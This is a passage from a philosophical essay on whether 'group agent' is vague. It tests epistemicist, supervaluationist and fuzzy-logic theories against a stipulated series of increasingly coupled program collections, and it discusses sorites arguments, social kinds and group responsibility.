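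Wright objects that this explains too little. If we could never reliably tell S52 from S53, we can't know that the cutoff lies between them. But we also can't know that it does *not* lie between S56 and S57, and nothing so far explains that. An inability to distinguish neighbours justifies a margin of only one step, which is compatible with knowing that S56 and S57 are both group agents. A margin of 12 steps would rule out this knowledge, so the epistemicist has to explain why the margin should be so wide. They can reasonably answer that usage could easily have shifted the cutoff by that much. But nobody has a way to measure how far the cutoff would move if usage changed, and the margin's width is chosen to fit the cases we already find borderline.

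The same explanation yields higher-order vagueness. Knowing that one knows that a system is a group agent requires a second margin of 12 steps, so it is possible only from S77 onwards. From S65 to S76, people can know that there is a group agent but can't know that they know it. If the same margin applies to the judgement that a system is borderline, one can know this only if all the systems within 12 steps on either side are borderline too. That would take a run of 25 borderline cases, and there are only 24, so on this simple model nobody can know of any system that it is a borderline case. The epistemicist could reply that such judgements have a smaller margin, or accept the result. Accepting it is less odd than it looks, since Wright, who rejects epistemicism, has also come to think that there are no definite borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

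### What could put the cutoff at S53

Many critics find epistemicism incredible because they can't see what would make S53 the cutoff, given that no one chose it. Williamson answers that a word's meaning depends on its overall use, in a way that may be too complicated for anyone to trace. If two communities used "group agent" in exactly the same way in the same surroundings, they would mean the same by it. Keefe replies that this dependence does not by itself produce a boundary. A rule that identical exam scripts must get identical marks doesn't determine the pass mark.

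Epistemicists can fairly respond that their opponents face a similar problem. If usage leaves several boundaries acceptable instead of singling out one, something must still determine exactly which ones are acceptable. As Domosławski explains, it is no easier to see how usage could do this than how it could single out one boundary. This response shows that rival theories may need hidden boundaries too, but it doesn't explain how usage singles out S53.

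Williamson suggests a default rule that a word doesn't apply to something unless the facts about use and the environment are enough to make it apply. Suppose that speakers are evenly split about whether S50 is a group agent, with equally good habits of speech on both sides. By this rule, S50 is not a group agent. Dorr asks whether there could be symmetrical cases that such a rule can't resolve, as when "Kilimanjaro" could equally well refer to either of two candidates for being the mountain. Predicates raise a similar worry, because where the rule puts the cutoff depends on which term speakers start with. They might instead have started with "loose collection" and defined a group agent as a collection that is not loose. Then, by the same rule, S50 would not be a loose collection, so it would be a group agent.

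The boundary might instead be a natural one. People used the word "gold" long before they knew about atomic numbers, and on a common view it always referred to the element with 79 protons, because that was the natural category closest to their usage. "Group agent" might likewise refer to a natural category of collections that nobody has discovered yet. Richardson considers this strategy for social categories in general and replies that several equally natural categories may be close to our usage, in which case we would still have to explain what makes the term refer to one rather than another.

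The best candidates for such a division come from systems whose behaviour changes abruptly as their parts become more tightly coupled. The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised a model of this for oscillators, which can represent flashing fireflies or pendulum clocks. Each of N oscillators has a natural speed, and each also adjusts its phase (its position in its cycle) towards the phases of the others:

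dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and K is the strength of the coupling. The quantity r measures synchrony, from 0 if the phases balance out to 1 if all the oscillators are at the same point in their cycles. In an infinite population, r remains at 0 until K reaches a critical value, K_c, and is positive above it. If the natural speeds follow a Lorentzian distribution, which is bell-shaped, then r = √(1 − K_c/K) above K_c. This makes r about 0.1 when K is 1 percent above K_c, 0.3 when it is 10 percent above, and 0.7 when it is twice K_c. If the natural speeds are instead spread evenly over a fixed range, r jumps from 0 to nearly 0.8 at K_c.

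So even a gradual increase in coupling can have an exact threshold, but only in an infinite population. A hundred oscillators with unrelated phases typically have an r of about 0.1 by chance, which is as much as the formula gives just above the critical value. Average synchrony in a group of this size rises smoothly as K increases, with no exact point at which it begins. This isn't a decisive objection to natural divisions, because boiling water also lacks a perfectly exact threshold, and the inexactness there is far too small to matter. With a hundred programs or a committee of nine, it is large enough to leave borderline cases.

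A more serious problem than size is that a jump is relevant only if it occurs in the abilities that make something an agent, such as repairing contradictions or carrying out a plan despite obstacles. Fireflies that begin to flash in unison do not thereby acquire a common goal or a common record of their surroundings, and if something stopped them flashing, they would not find another way to achieve anything. Group agents also do not need to be synchronised, since a good plan for the hundred shops may have some of them order ice cream while others run down their stock. Some systems may well have jumps in the relevant abilities. But the ability to repair contradictions might jump at one strength of coupling and the ability to carry out plans at another, which would again leave Richardson's several equally natural divisions. A committee and an ant colony might also have their jumps in quite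 different places, or have none.

### Hidden boundaries and social kinds

Epistemicism faces a further difficulty with groups that it does not face with heaps. Many philosophers think that people's attitudes determine what counts as money, a marriage or a Supreme Court judge. If the members' attitudes also determine what counts as a group agent, the cutoff would exist only because of those attitudes, and it seems impossible for it to be hidden from the members.

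Philosophers who study social categories disagree about whether this kind of problem counts against realists or their opponents. Franda (2021), in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries*, uses vagueness against realists, who think that categories such as money and economic recession have boundaries independent of our thought. There are plainly borderline recessions. A realist might say that the boundary itself is blurred in reality, but whether anything other than our words and concepts can be vague is highly controversial. Or she might say that our concepts are blurred and the real categories have sharp boundaries that we haven't discovered. Franda argues that the recessions economists study would then not be a real category, although realists wanted to show that the social sciences discover real ones. Franda concludes that we construct social categories and that their vagueness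 belongs to our concepts.

*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues the opposite, that a category cannot be vague if people's attitudes fix the conditions for belonging to it. Those people could not be mistaken about the conditions, so they would have infallible access to what belongs to the category. There would be no ignorance for an epistemicist to point to, and no unsettled meaning either. According to the paper, leaving the conditions to experts does not help, because the experts would then have infallible access, and real experts disagree. For example, the Bank of England excludes shares in money market funds from its measure of money, while the European Central Bank includes them. The paper recommends a realist account on which categories are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism.

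This argument is weakest where it moves from knowing the conditions to knowing what satisfies them. A club can decide that its oldest member will be its president. The members have fixed the condition completely and can't be wrong about what it is, but if several of them have lost their birth certificates, perhaps nobody knows who the president is. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, makes the corresponding point about language, that understanding what we say does not reveal whether it is true. The members of a group could therefore fix the condition for being a group agent and still not know whether their group meets it.

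This removes the impossibility, but the president's case is easier than the epistemicist's, because the members' dates of birth determine who is oldest whether or not anyone remembers them. If the club instead admits "well-organised committees", its members supply only the words, and the wider community's use of "well-organised" would have to set an exact boundary. Whether usage can do this is the same question that arose about S53.

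Richardson raises a problem that remains even for precise words. Suppose that a group counts as a club if it has most of the features of a model club, and as a non-club if it has most of the features of a model non-club. Some groups will meet neither condition. Nobody lacks any information about them, so their status can't be a matter of ignorance. The example is good, but like the case of the legislature that made no provision for some associations, it involves an incomplete definition, which differs from ordinary vagueness. An epistemicist can admit that some definitions are incomplete and still hold that "group agent", as people actually use it, has a cutoff.

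In any case, group agency probably does not depend on attitudes in the way that money may. *Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026) describes many social categories as opaque, meaning that they can be useful in explanations without depending on attitudes directed at them. A country can be in recession even if nobody there has the concept of a recession. Group agency is similar on List and Pettit's conditions. The programs in S100 form a group agent because of how they represent the shops and carry out plans, and none of them needs a view about whether they form one. Members of human groups usually have to understand their own parts, but they don't need to decide what counts as an agent. If Townsend is right that recognition by others matters, attitudes play some role, but that role would not let those others know exactly where the boundary is.

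### Acting on a hidden fact

If epistemicism is true, we can treat borderline agency like any other uncertain fact. Suppose we have no reason to favour any cutoff from S41 to S65 over another. Each of the 25 possible cutoffs then has a probability of 4 percent. S50 is a group agent if the cutoff is anywhere from S41 to S50, so the probability that it is one is 40 percent. For S60 the probability is 80 percent. These figures measure our uncertainty about whether there is a group agent, and they don't mean that S50 is a group agent to degree 0.4.

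They also help explain why the sorites argument is tempting. Any particular step is at least 96 percent likely to make no difference. From this, people can easily conclude that no step makes a difference, just as someone who is nearly sure that each ticket in a small lottery will lose might forget that one has to win.

The approach extends to responsibility. Suppose people ran the hundred shops, organised as in S50, and one of their common decisions injured a customer. If only an agent can be responsible, there is a 40 percent chance that the group itself is to blame, in addition to any blame its members deserve. A court that required responsibility to be more likely than not would not hold the group liable. For a group organised as in S53, the probability is 52 percent, so the court could hold it liable.

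Further investigation could show that the managers shared more decisions than anyone had thought. But unlike in an ordinary trial, once the court knows exactly how they were organised, no witness can improve on the 40 percent. Learning that a case is borderline should still affect what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ferry that is a borderline case of "seaworthy". Someone who learns this is no longer entitled to believe that the ferry is seaworthy, and on an epistemicist view she can weigh the chance that it isn't against the drawbacks of waiting for another boat.

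The difference a hidden cutoff would make to the groups themselves is harder to accept. Two groups organised as in S52 and S53 could make the same decision for the same reasons and cause the same injury, yet only one would be an agent that could be blamed. An epistemicist can reduce this difference by making responsibility depend on how well a group can foresee and control what it does, which changes little from one step to the next. But then the cutoff for agency matters much less to responsibility than it first seemed to.

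## The view that several ways of drawing the line are acceptable

Supervaluationists agree with epistemicists that some system in the coupling series is the first group agent, but they deny there is any fact about which one. Usage of "group agent" rules out a cutoff at S10 or S90, but on this view neither usage nor anything else decides between S52 and S53. Kit Fine (1975) set out an early and detailed version of the theory in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, and Keefe later defended it in a book. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, suspects that many philosophers favour it because its rivals seem to require either boundaries that nobody has noticed or radical changes to logic.

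### Twenty-five admissible thresholds

Fine thinks of vagueness as a deficiency in a word's meaning, which speakers could make good by deciding further cases. Each way of completing the meaning is a precisification. For "group agent", a precisification can take the form of a threshold k, so that Si is a group agent if i is at least k and otherwise is not. Since S40 is clearly not a group agent and S65 clearly is, k can be any number from 41 to 65, which gives 25 admissible thresholds. (Precisifications could also differ in how much weight they give to a common record or a common plan, but these grow together in the coupling series, so a single threshold is enough.)

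A precisification must respect the clear cases and also the rule that if a system is a group agent, so is every more tightly coupled one. Without this rule, the 24 borderline cases in the series could be sorted into agents and non-agents in more than 16 million ways, most of them absurd. Some of these classifications count S50 as a group agent but not S51, although the programs in S51 share everything that those in S50 share, plus one more kind of decision. Only 25 of the classifications satisfy the rule.

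Fine calls such links penumbral connections, after the penumbra (half-shadow) of borderline cases around a word. Some connect different cases of one word. In his example, if Herbert is to count as bald, so is a man with fewer hairs. Others connect different words. If a blob on the border between red and pink is to count as red, it can't also count as pink. "Group agent" and "aggregate" are connected in this way. An aggregate is by definition not itself an agent, so any threshold that makes S50 a group agent also stops it from being an aggregate.

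For Fine, then, a vague sentence is true if it is true on all admissible precisifications, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. He calls this a principle of non-pedantry, because speakers needn't settle exactly what they mean when every way of settling it would leave the sentence true. Applied to the coupling series, the theory gives these results:

| Sentence | Thresholds on which it is true | Verdict |
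| --- | --- | --- |
| S70 is a group agent | all 25 | true |
| S50 is a group agent | 10 (S41 to S50) | neither |
| S50 is a group agent or it is not | all 25 | true |
| S50 is a group agent and S60 is not | none | false |
| S60 is a group agent and S50 is not | 10 (S51 to S60) | neither |
| There is a first group agent | all 25 | true |
| S53 is the first group agent | 1 (S53) | neither |

For the supervaluationist, it matters only whether a sentence is true on all, some or none of the acceptable thresholds. S60 is a group agent on 20 thresholds and S50 on only 10, but "S60 is a group agent" and "S50 is a group agent" have the same status because each is true on some thresholds and not on others. The epistemicist treated the corresponding figures of 80 and 40 percent as probabilities about where a hidden cutoff lies. The supervaluationist cannot do this, because on this view there is no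 hidden cutoff.

The fourth and fifth rows illustrate Fine's main argument for the theory. Each joins a sentence about S50 to one about S60, and all of these simpler sentences are neither true nor false. Yet the first combination is false and the second is unsettled, so nobody can work out the status of an "and" sentence from the status of its parts alone. Fine makes the same point with his blob. "It is pink and it is red" is false, whereas "it is pink and it is small" is unsettled if the blob is also a borderline case of "small". He argues that explaining this difference requires considering how words can become more precise together.

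### Where the sorites argument fails

The sorites argument has two premises. The first, "S0 is not a group agent", is true on all 25 thresholds. The second, the tolerance premise that if Si is not a group agent then neither is the next system, is false on all 25, so it is false on this theory. If the threshold is S53, the premise fails at the step from S52 to S53, and if the threshold is S60, it fails at the step from S59 to S60.

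The premise is false, but none of the hundred conditional statements that make it up is false. Of these, 75 are true on every threshold. Each of the other 25 is true on 24 thresholds and false on one, so it is neither true nor false.

Fine suggests two reasons why the premise seems true. First, any particular place for it to fail looks arbitrary. This can happen without vagueness, as when we are tempted to think that if some number of straws doesn't break a camel's back, one more won't. Second, the failing step differs from one precisification to another, so someone who checks the steps one at a time never finds one that is false and can easily conclude that they are all true.

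Fine also denies that rejecting the premise makes the word precise. "Group agent" would be precise only if the same system were the first group agent on every admissible precisification. It is not enough that each precisification has some first group agent.

### A first group agent that is no system in particular

Many people find it hard to accept that there is a first group agent when no system can truly be called the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a worry about honesty, because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a last day of childhood and then adds that she doesn't mean there really is a sharp threshold.

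Fine replies by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing and someone says "John went to the bank". This is true if "bank" means the side of a river and false if it means a place that keeps money. "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both readings, but neither half is true on both. So an "or" sentence can be true without a true part, and a "there is" sentence about a finite series is in effect a long "or" sentence. In an everyday parallel, a customer orders a loaf, though there may be no particular loaf in the shop that she ordered. The parallel is limited, because her order concerns what she wants, while the claim about the series concerns what there is.

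Critics reply that a sentence has to mean something definite before it can be true. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Tye objects that if speakers could have disambiguated a sentence but didn't, we can say at most that it would have had a truth value if they had. *Vague so untrue* defends the more sweeping view that vague sentences are not true at all. On that view, even "S100 is a group agent" isn't true. But no reasonable decision about the words could make that sentence false, which seems a good reason to call it true, and it counts as true under Fine's principle of non-pedantry. The critics can still insist that this is only a useful substitute for truth.

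The theory is also incompatible with a familiar principle about truth, which Williamson assumed in his argument against truth-value gaps: if someone says that P, what they say is true if and only if P. This principle fails if truth means truth on every precisification. Either S50 is a group agent or it isn't, so the principle would make one of those two claims true and leave no gap. Fine therefore distinguishes two notions of truth. One obeys the principle, so "it is true that S50 is a group agent" is exactly as vague as "S50 is a group agent". The other is definite truth, or truth on every precisification, which he takes to be the ordinary notion.

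This distinction allows supervaluationists to accept most of Dorr's argument that there is something we don't know about S50. S50 is a group agent on ten thresholds, where we don't know that it is, and isn't one on the other fifteen, where we don't know that it isn't. So "there is something about S50 that we don't know" comes out true. But supervaluationists deny that we are missing any definite fact.

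The word "definitely" also causes the theory's one departure from standard logic, as Fine presents it. If "S50 is a group agent" were true on every threshold, then "S50 is definitely a group agent" would be true as well, so the second sentence follows from the first. But "if S50 is a group agent, then it is definitely a group agent" is not true, because it fails on the ten thresholds that make S50 a group agent. In standard logic, when one claim follows from another, the "if" sentence joining them is always true, and that rule fails here. According to the encyclopedia, proofs by contradiction are affected too, since deriving a contradiction from a claim may show only that it isn't true and leave open whether it is false. This departure is a smaller problem than a hidden cutoff, but it weakens the claim that the theory preserves standard logic.

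### Why borderline cases feel hard

Stephen Schiffer objects that supervaluationism makes borderline cases too easy. His objection, which MacFarlane discusses in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, starts from Wright's observation that borderline cases generally strike us as hard. If Harry is borderline bald and supervaluationism is correct, Schiffer argues, we should recognise that "Harry is bald" is neither true nor false and lose any temptation to call him bald or to call him not bald. In fact we feel pulled both ways. Likewise, someone who has read S50's records can see why one would call it a group agent and why one wouldn't, so she doesn't calmly report that the question has no answer.

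One reply uses the first of Fine's two notions of truth. In that sense, "it is true that S50 is a group agent" is correct on ten thresholds, and "it is false that S50 is a group agent" is correct on fifteen. Each answer fits some acceptable way of using the words, so being drawn to both is natural. MacFarlane defends degree theories similarly, arguing that "it is true that Harry is bald" should be true to the same degree as "Harry is bald", and not simply false whenever Harry is a borderline case.

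Schiffer also seems to treat "neither true nor false" as a third condition that S50 could be in, alongside being a group agent and not being one. Supervaluationists reject this. On every threshold, S50 either is a group agent or is not one, so "S50 neither is a group agent nor fails to be one" is false. The gap concerns whether the sentence "S50 is a group agent" is definitely true, and someone thinking about S50 will normally be thinking about the system rather than the sentence.

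These replies explain why we are pulled both ways, but not why the question seems to have an answer that we might find with more effort. Supervaluationists can say that people often don't know whether a case is borderline, and so don't know whether to stop looking. That is plausible for the half-organised committee, but less so for S50, which everyone knows is in the middle of the borderline cases. Anyone who still feels that there is an answer to find about S50 has some reason to prefer epistemicism, though this feeling is not strong evidence that a hidden answer exists.

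### Where the admissible thresholds end

The exact list of admissible thresholds, from S41 to S65, was a stipulation. If S41 is an acceptable threshold, it is hard to see why S40 isn't. The theory was meant to avoid a hidden boundary, but a fixed list would create two sharp ones, one between systems that are definitely not group agents and borderline cases, and another between borderline cases and definite group agents.

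Fine responds by applying the same method again. Just as there are several admissible thresholds, there can be several admissible lists of thresholds. Suppose we relax the stipulation and accept three lists: S41 to S65, a longer one from S39 to S67, and a shorter one from S43 to S63. The systems then fall into five groups.

| Systems | Status on the three lists |
| --- | --- |
| S0 to S38 | definitely not group agents on all three |
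| S39 to S42 | borderline on some, definitely not group agents on others |
| S43 to S62 | borderline on all three |
| S63 to S66 | borderline on some, definitely group agents on others |
| S67 to S100 | definitely group agents on all three |

S50 is now definitely a borderline case, and it is unsettled whether S64 is one. But the three lists are exact, so the sharp boundaries remain, and there are now more of them. We could allow several collections of lists, then several collections of those, but Fine sees no natural place to stop.

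Fine considers two ways to end this. One is to count anything borderline at any level as a clear borderline case, which makes definite truth exact again and brings back the two boundaries. The other is to accept that the set of admissible precisifications is itself vague, so what a word means would be "an intrinsically vague fact". The second seems closer to how people use words. A supervaluationist can use the vague word "admissible" to explain vagueness, much as a grammar of English can be written in English. Fine also points out that the logic still holds, because a sentence such as "S50 is a group agent or it is not" is true on any precisification, whether or not it is clear which ones are admissible.

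A paradox makes it difficult to hold that there are no sharp boundaries at any level. *Higher Order Vagueness*, a thesis on the subject, argues that such paradoxes seriously threaten our ability to make sense of higher-order vagueness. One can construct an example from the coupling series by making these assumptions:

- No system that is definitely a group agent comes just after one that is definitely not.
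- No system that is definitely definitely a group agent comes just after one that is definitely not definitely a group agent, and so on for any number of repetitions.
- Whatever we have established is definitely so. (This is the inference to "definitely" that supervaluationists accept.)

S0 is not a group agent, so it is definitely not one. By the first assumption, S1 is not definitely a group agent. So S1 is definitely not definitely a group agent, and by the second assumption S2 is not definitely definitely one. Each step adds another "definitely", so after a hundred steps we can conclude that it is not the case that S100 is a group agent with a hundred "definitely"s in front. But S100 is a group agent, so by the third assumption it is definitely one, definitely definitely one, and so on up to a hundred "definitely"s.

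Supervaluationists who keep the third assumption must therefore accept a sharp boundary for "definitely" at some number of repetitions. Fine remarks that we seem to have no intuitions beyond the second or third order of vagueness, so a sharp boundary at the fortieth would be much less shocking than a sharp first group agent. Still, the theory only reduces the problem of hidden boundaries. Fine no longer holds this view. According to the encyclopedia, he has argued since 2020 that no case is borderline by itself and that only a whole range of cases can be indeterminate. The coupling series could then be vague even though S50 on its own was not.

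### Words, groups and the world

Supervaluationism usually goes with the idea that vagueness is a matter of words. On this view, the facts about what the programs in S50 do are settled, and speakers just haven't decided whether to call the result a group agent. But the world itself could also be indeterminate. Fine gives the example of someone who presses a hand against his eyes and "sees stars". If the experience is precise and only the word "many" is vague, then either he sees many stars or he doesn't. Fine thinks that if the experience itself is vague, even that may not be true.

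The encyclopedia lists Barnes and Williams (2011) among those who hope to treat vagueness together with other kinds of indeterminacy, such as that of an open future. The comparison shows how indeterminacy in the world could share the structure of supervaluationism. If nothing yet settles whether it will rain here a year from now, then it rains in some of the complete futures that remain open and not in others, although the word "rain" is clear enough. Similarly, there might be several complete ways for S50 to be, in some of which it has aims of its own, and nothing in reality that settles which is the actual one, so making the words more precise would not remove the indeterminacy.

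Gareth Evans published a short argument against vague objects in 1978. Suppose it is indefinite whether A is the same thing as B, and that this isn't due to vagueness in the names. A is definitely the same thing as A, but B is not definitely the same thing as A. So A has a property that B lacks, which means they are different things and the question was not indefinite after all. Some logicians reject steps in this argument. Even if it succeeds, it rules out only vague identity. It doesn't rule out a system for which it is indefinite whether it has aims, just as ruling out vague identities between people would not rule out borderline baldness.

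Social groups may seem especially likely to be indeterminate in themselves. Brännmark (2023), in *Three sources of social indeterminacy*, starts from the common view that people's ideas help to make social things what they are. Those ideas are often unclear and disorganised, so we should expect social things to be unclear too. He leaves open whether this indeterminacy is in the world. He quotes Katherine Hawley's test, on which indeterminacy is in the world if it doesn't result from undecided meanings in the sentence concerned. Social indeterminacy might fail this test, he notes, because it ultimately comes from people's ideas.

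We can apply the distinction by replacing the vague word with an exact one and checking whether the problem remains. In the coupling series it disappears, so the vagueness there is in our words. If "group agent" means a collection that shares at least 53 of its hundred kinds of decision, the records show that S50 isn't one, and no question is left over. But suppose the members of the half-organised committee have never settled whether an email from the chair counts as a decision of the committee. Even if we defined a group agent as a collection that carries out at least 80 percent of its decisions, it would be unclear whether the committee qualified, because it would be unclear how many decisions it had made. A defender of the linguistic view can reply that "decision of the committee" is one more vague phrase. But outsiders can't remove this vagueness by choosing their words more carefully,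 as they can with S50, because the committee's own members have left the matter open. Whatever we call it, some of the vagueness of human groups is therefore in how they are arranged.

### Frames of reference

A group of reinforcement-learning researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have reached a conclusion that resembles supervaluationism from a different direction. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, which consists of four commitments:

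- a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- a choice of causal variables, which determines whether the system is the source of its own actions;
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones;
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

On this view, an agent's boundary, its goals and what counts as adapting are all open to choice. A person's boundary may or may not include the stick she is holding. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as pursuing 20 degrees, and a rock as pursuing rolling downhill, so something besides their behaviour has to rule such goals out. Even a fixed rule that links each input to an output is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

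S50 could likewise be an agent in one frame and not in another. If we draw a boundary around each program, we find a hundred small agents, but if we draw one around all of them, we may find a single large agent. These frames resemble a range of precisifications. One difference is that changing the boundary changes which thing we are asking about, whereas supervaluationists keep S50 fixed and vary the meaning of "group agent". Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary might seem different in kind from the other commitments, and they base their argument on all four.

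If agency is relative to a frame, the question of whether something is an agent is incomplete until someone states the frame. But speakers can use "group agent" without choosing a threshold if several are acceptable, and "S100 is a group agent" is true whichever of these they might have chosen. Agency could also be relative to a frame without being vague, just as a train's speed depends on a frame of reference but may be exactly 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Stating a frame may still leave some vagueness. If the frame counts a goal as meaningful when it makes behaviour "much easier" to predict, S50 may be a borderline case within that frame.

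The biggest difference is which frames are allowed. Abel and colleagues call the choice of commitments arbitrary. If any frame were as good as any other, almost nothing would be an agent in all of them, and a rock would be an agent in some. Supervaluationists can call S100 an agent and S0 not one because they exclude precisifications that get the clear cases wrong. Abel and colleagues recognise that they need a principle for selecting frames. They mention Daniel Dennett's suggestion of choosing the frame most useful for prediction and explanation, but leave the question open. Such a principle could let the admissible frames play much the same role as admissible precisifications. Without one, their argument shows only that defining agency requires choices, and gives no reason to think the choices are equally good.

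### Who is answerable?

Suppose again that people run the hundred shops, organised as in S50, and that one of their common decisions injures a customer. Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a group that is not an agent cannot have obligations. Her first premise is that such a group can't make decisions. If everyone on an internet forum decides to help stop climate change, each person has made her own decision, even if others talked her into it, and the forum has made none. Her second premise is that only something that can make decisions can have obligations. Obligations are meant to guide action, and we address demands and advice not to volcanoes but to people and companies, which can decide how to respond. Collins also points out that someone excused from an obligation may still owe an apology or compensation, which is never true of something that can't make decisions.

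Collins uses Carol Rovane's test for group agency, which is whether there is a commitment to making the group's beliefs and preferences fit together as a whole. She limits her argument to large groups that everyone agrees fail the test, such as humanity or all carbon emitters. S50 is an unclear case, but supervaluationism makes it possible to extend her argument to it. On fifteen thresholds S50 is not a group agent, so it can't owe the customer anything. On the other ten it can, and we may suppose that it does. If we add the principle that the members owe compensation whenever the group can't, "either the group or its members are answerable" is true on all 25 thresholds, and therefore true. Neither "the group is answerable" nor "the members are answerable" is true, because neither holds on every threshold.

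This result depends on the added principle, which Collins's argument doesn't provide. She argues that certain groups have no obligations, but it doesn't follow that somebody else must have them. If each manager played a small and blameless part in the decision, perhaps nobody owes the customer anything on the fifteen thresholds, and then even the "either ... or" sentence is not true.

Abilities are different, according to Collins, because a group can have them without being an agent. A mob can storm a building that no member could storm alone. If the hundred managers would reliably have prevented the injury by each doing their part, then they were able to prevent it, whichever threshold we choose. So it can be true that the group could have prevented the injury, and neither true nor false that it ought to have done so. (Collins allows that ability may be vague too, since there is no exact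 point at which the members' efforts become reliable enough.)

The customer needs to know where to send her claim, and she can't learn that from an "either ... or" sentence. The group and its members can each reply, correctly, that it isn't true that they owe her anything. If obligations are supposed to guide action, as Collins thinks, an obligation with no definite bearer guides it very badly. If epistemicism were true, a court could at least estimate the probability that the group was an agent, but on this view there is no hidden fact about whether it was. The encyclopedia describes a distinction by the philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson that suits such cases, between whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving and whether the law should *count* it as drunk driving. Judges may be no better than anyone else at answering the first question, but they may be better at answering the second if they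 know what the legislature intended.

A court could therefore decide to count S50 as a group agent, perhaps because the chain can pay and the managers can't. The court would neither discover a fact about S50 nor contradict anything already true. If later courts followed the decision, they would also have to count every more tightly organised group as an agent. Only the ten thresholds from S41 to S50 would remain admissible, and the groups from S41 to S49 would still be borderline.

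## The view that "is an agent" can be partly true

Degree theorists hold that "S50 is a group agent" is partly true. On their view, the degree of truth of "Si is a group agent" rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the programs share more kinds of decision, so no single step has to turn a collection into an agent. Epistemicists think instead that "S50 is a group agent" has a truth value nobody can discover, and supervaluationists think it has none.

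### More of an agent, or more truly an agent

This view differs from the view that agency itself comes in degrees, though the two are easy to confuse. A woman of 210 cm is taller than a woman of 200 cm, but "she is tall" is wholly true of both, so height can keep increasing after the sentence is as true as it can be. A degree theorist would also allow a sentence to be partly true when the property it describes doesn't come in degrees. If a boy can just brush the top shelf with his fingertips, he is a borderline case of "tall enough to reach the shelf", and the degree theorist would call it partly true that he is tall enough. But people don't have more or less of the property of being tall enough. If both his parents can reach the shelf, neither is "more tall enough" than the other.

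In the same way, S100 may be more of an agent than S70 because it repairs more of its contradictions, even though "it is a group agent" is wholly true of both. Or perhaps all agents are equally agents, just as Amaya allows that all adults may be equally adult, and it is still only partly true that S50 is an agent. A value of 0.4 for S50 therefore doesn't mean that S50 has 40 percent of S100's agency. Whether agency can be measured as a quantity is a separate question.

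According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some degree theorists argue that if John is balder than Jo, then "John is bald" is truer than "Jo is bald". The two tall women are a problem for any simple version of this idea, since one is taller but "she is tall" is equally true of both. Cintula, Grimau and colleagues (2022), in *These degrees go to eleven*, claim that their version accounts well for such comparisons and for terms that are graded but precise.

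### The fuzzy rules

The best-known degree theories use fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on sets to which things belong to a degree. We can apply it to the coupling series by giving "Si is a group agent" the value (i − 40)/25 between S40 and S65. The value is 0 at S40 and rises by 0.04 at each step, reaching 0.4 at S50, 0.8 at S60, and 1 at S65. These values are stipulations, like the verdicts they are based on.

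The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the usual rules for combining sentences. If A has the value a and B has the value b, they are:

| Sentence | Value | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not A | 1 − a | "S50 is not a group agent" is 0.6 true |
| A and B | the lower of a and b | "S50 and S60 are both group agents" is 0.4 true |
| A or B | the higher of a and b | "S50 or S60 is a group agent" is 0.8 true |
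| if A then B | 1 if b is at least a, otherwise 1 − a + b | "If S60 is a group agent, so is S50" is 0.6 true |

The rule for "if" comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. An "if" sentence is wholly true unless its second part is less true than its first, in which case its value is 1 minus the difference. All four rules agree with classical logic when every value is 0 or 1. They are also truth-functional, meaning the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts.

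### How truth runs out

Of the hundred conditionals in the sorites argument, 75 connect two systems with the same value, so they are wholly true. In each of the other 25, the second part is 0.04 less true than the first, which makes the conditional 0.96 true. These 25 differences add up to 1, so the successive conclusions go from wholly true to wholly false. "S41 is not a group agent" is 0.96 true, "S45 is not" is 0.8 true, "S55 is not" is 0.4 true, and "S65 is not" is wholly false.

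This is an attractive explanation of why the argument is tempting. Each conditional seems true because it is nearly true, and in everyday reasoning a shortfall of 0.04 does no harm. The general tolerance premise, that no step makes a difference, seems true for the same reason. In fuzzy logic, a general statement is as true as its least true instance, so this premise is also 0.96 true. By contrast, the epistemicist's 96 percent for each step did not carry over to the general premise, because some step was certain to make the difference.

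The explanation depends on the choice of rule for "if". When b is lower than a, one other standard rule gives "if A then B" the value b/a, and another gives it the value b. In the conditional from S64 to S65, the first part is 0.04 true and the second part is 0 true, so either rule would make the conditional wholly false and bring back a sharp boundary.

Degree theorists also have to say whether the sorites argument is valid. Machina proposed in 1976 that the conclusion of a valid argument is never less true than its least true premise. By this standard even one step of the argument is invalid, because "S45 is not a group agent" is 0.8 true and the next conditional is 0.96 true, but "S46 is not a group agent" is only 0.76 true. Others require only that wholly true premises lead to a wholly true conclusion. By that standard the sorites argument is valid, but we learn nothing from its validity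 about what follows from premises that are nearly true. Dorothy Edgington, who has a degree theory of her own, complains that Machina's approach leaves us "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness", and Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, extends the complaint to the second approach.

The complaint is too strong, because Łukasiewicz's rule limits how much truth an inference can lose. When we infer B from A and "if A then B", B falls short of full truth by no more than the sum of the two premises' shortfalls. If both premises are 0.96 true, the conclusion is at least 0.92 true, so short arguments from nearly true premises are still fairly safe.

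Keefe's harder case is the short form of the sorites argument, which has only two premises, one wholly true and the other 0.96 true, and a wholly false conclusion. The fuzzy logician can answer that the argument is longer than it looks, because it uses the general premise again at every step. Many fuzzy logics account for repeated use with a second, stricter "and", which gives "A and B" the value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Using a premise that is 0.96 true twice gives 0.92, and using it 25 times gives 0. This seems a good answer, although it requires people to count how often they rely on a generalisation, which hardly anyone does.

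### A contradiction that is 0.4 true

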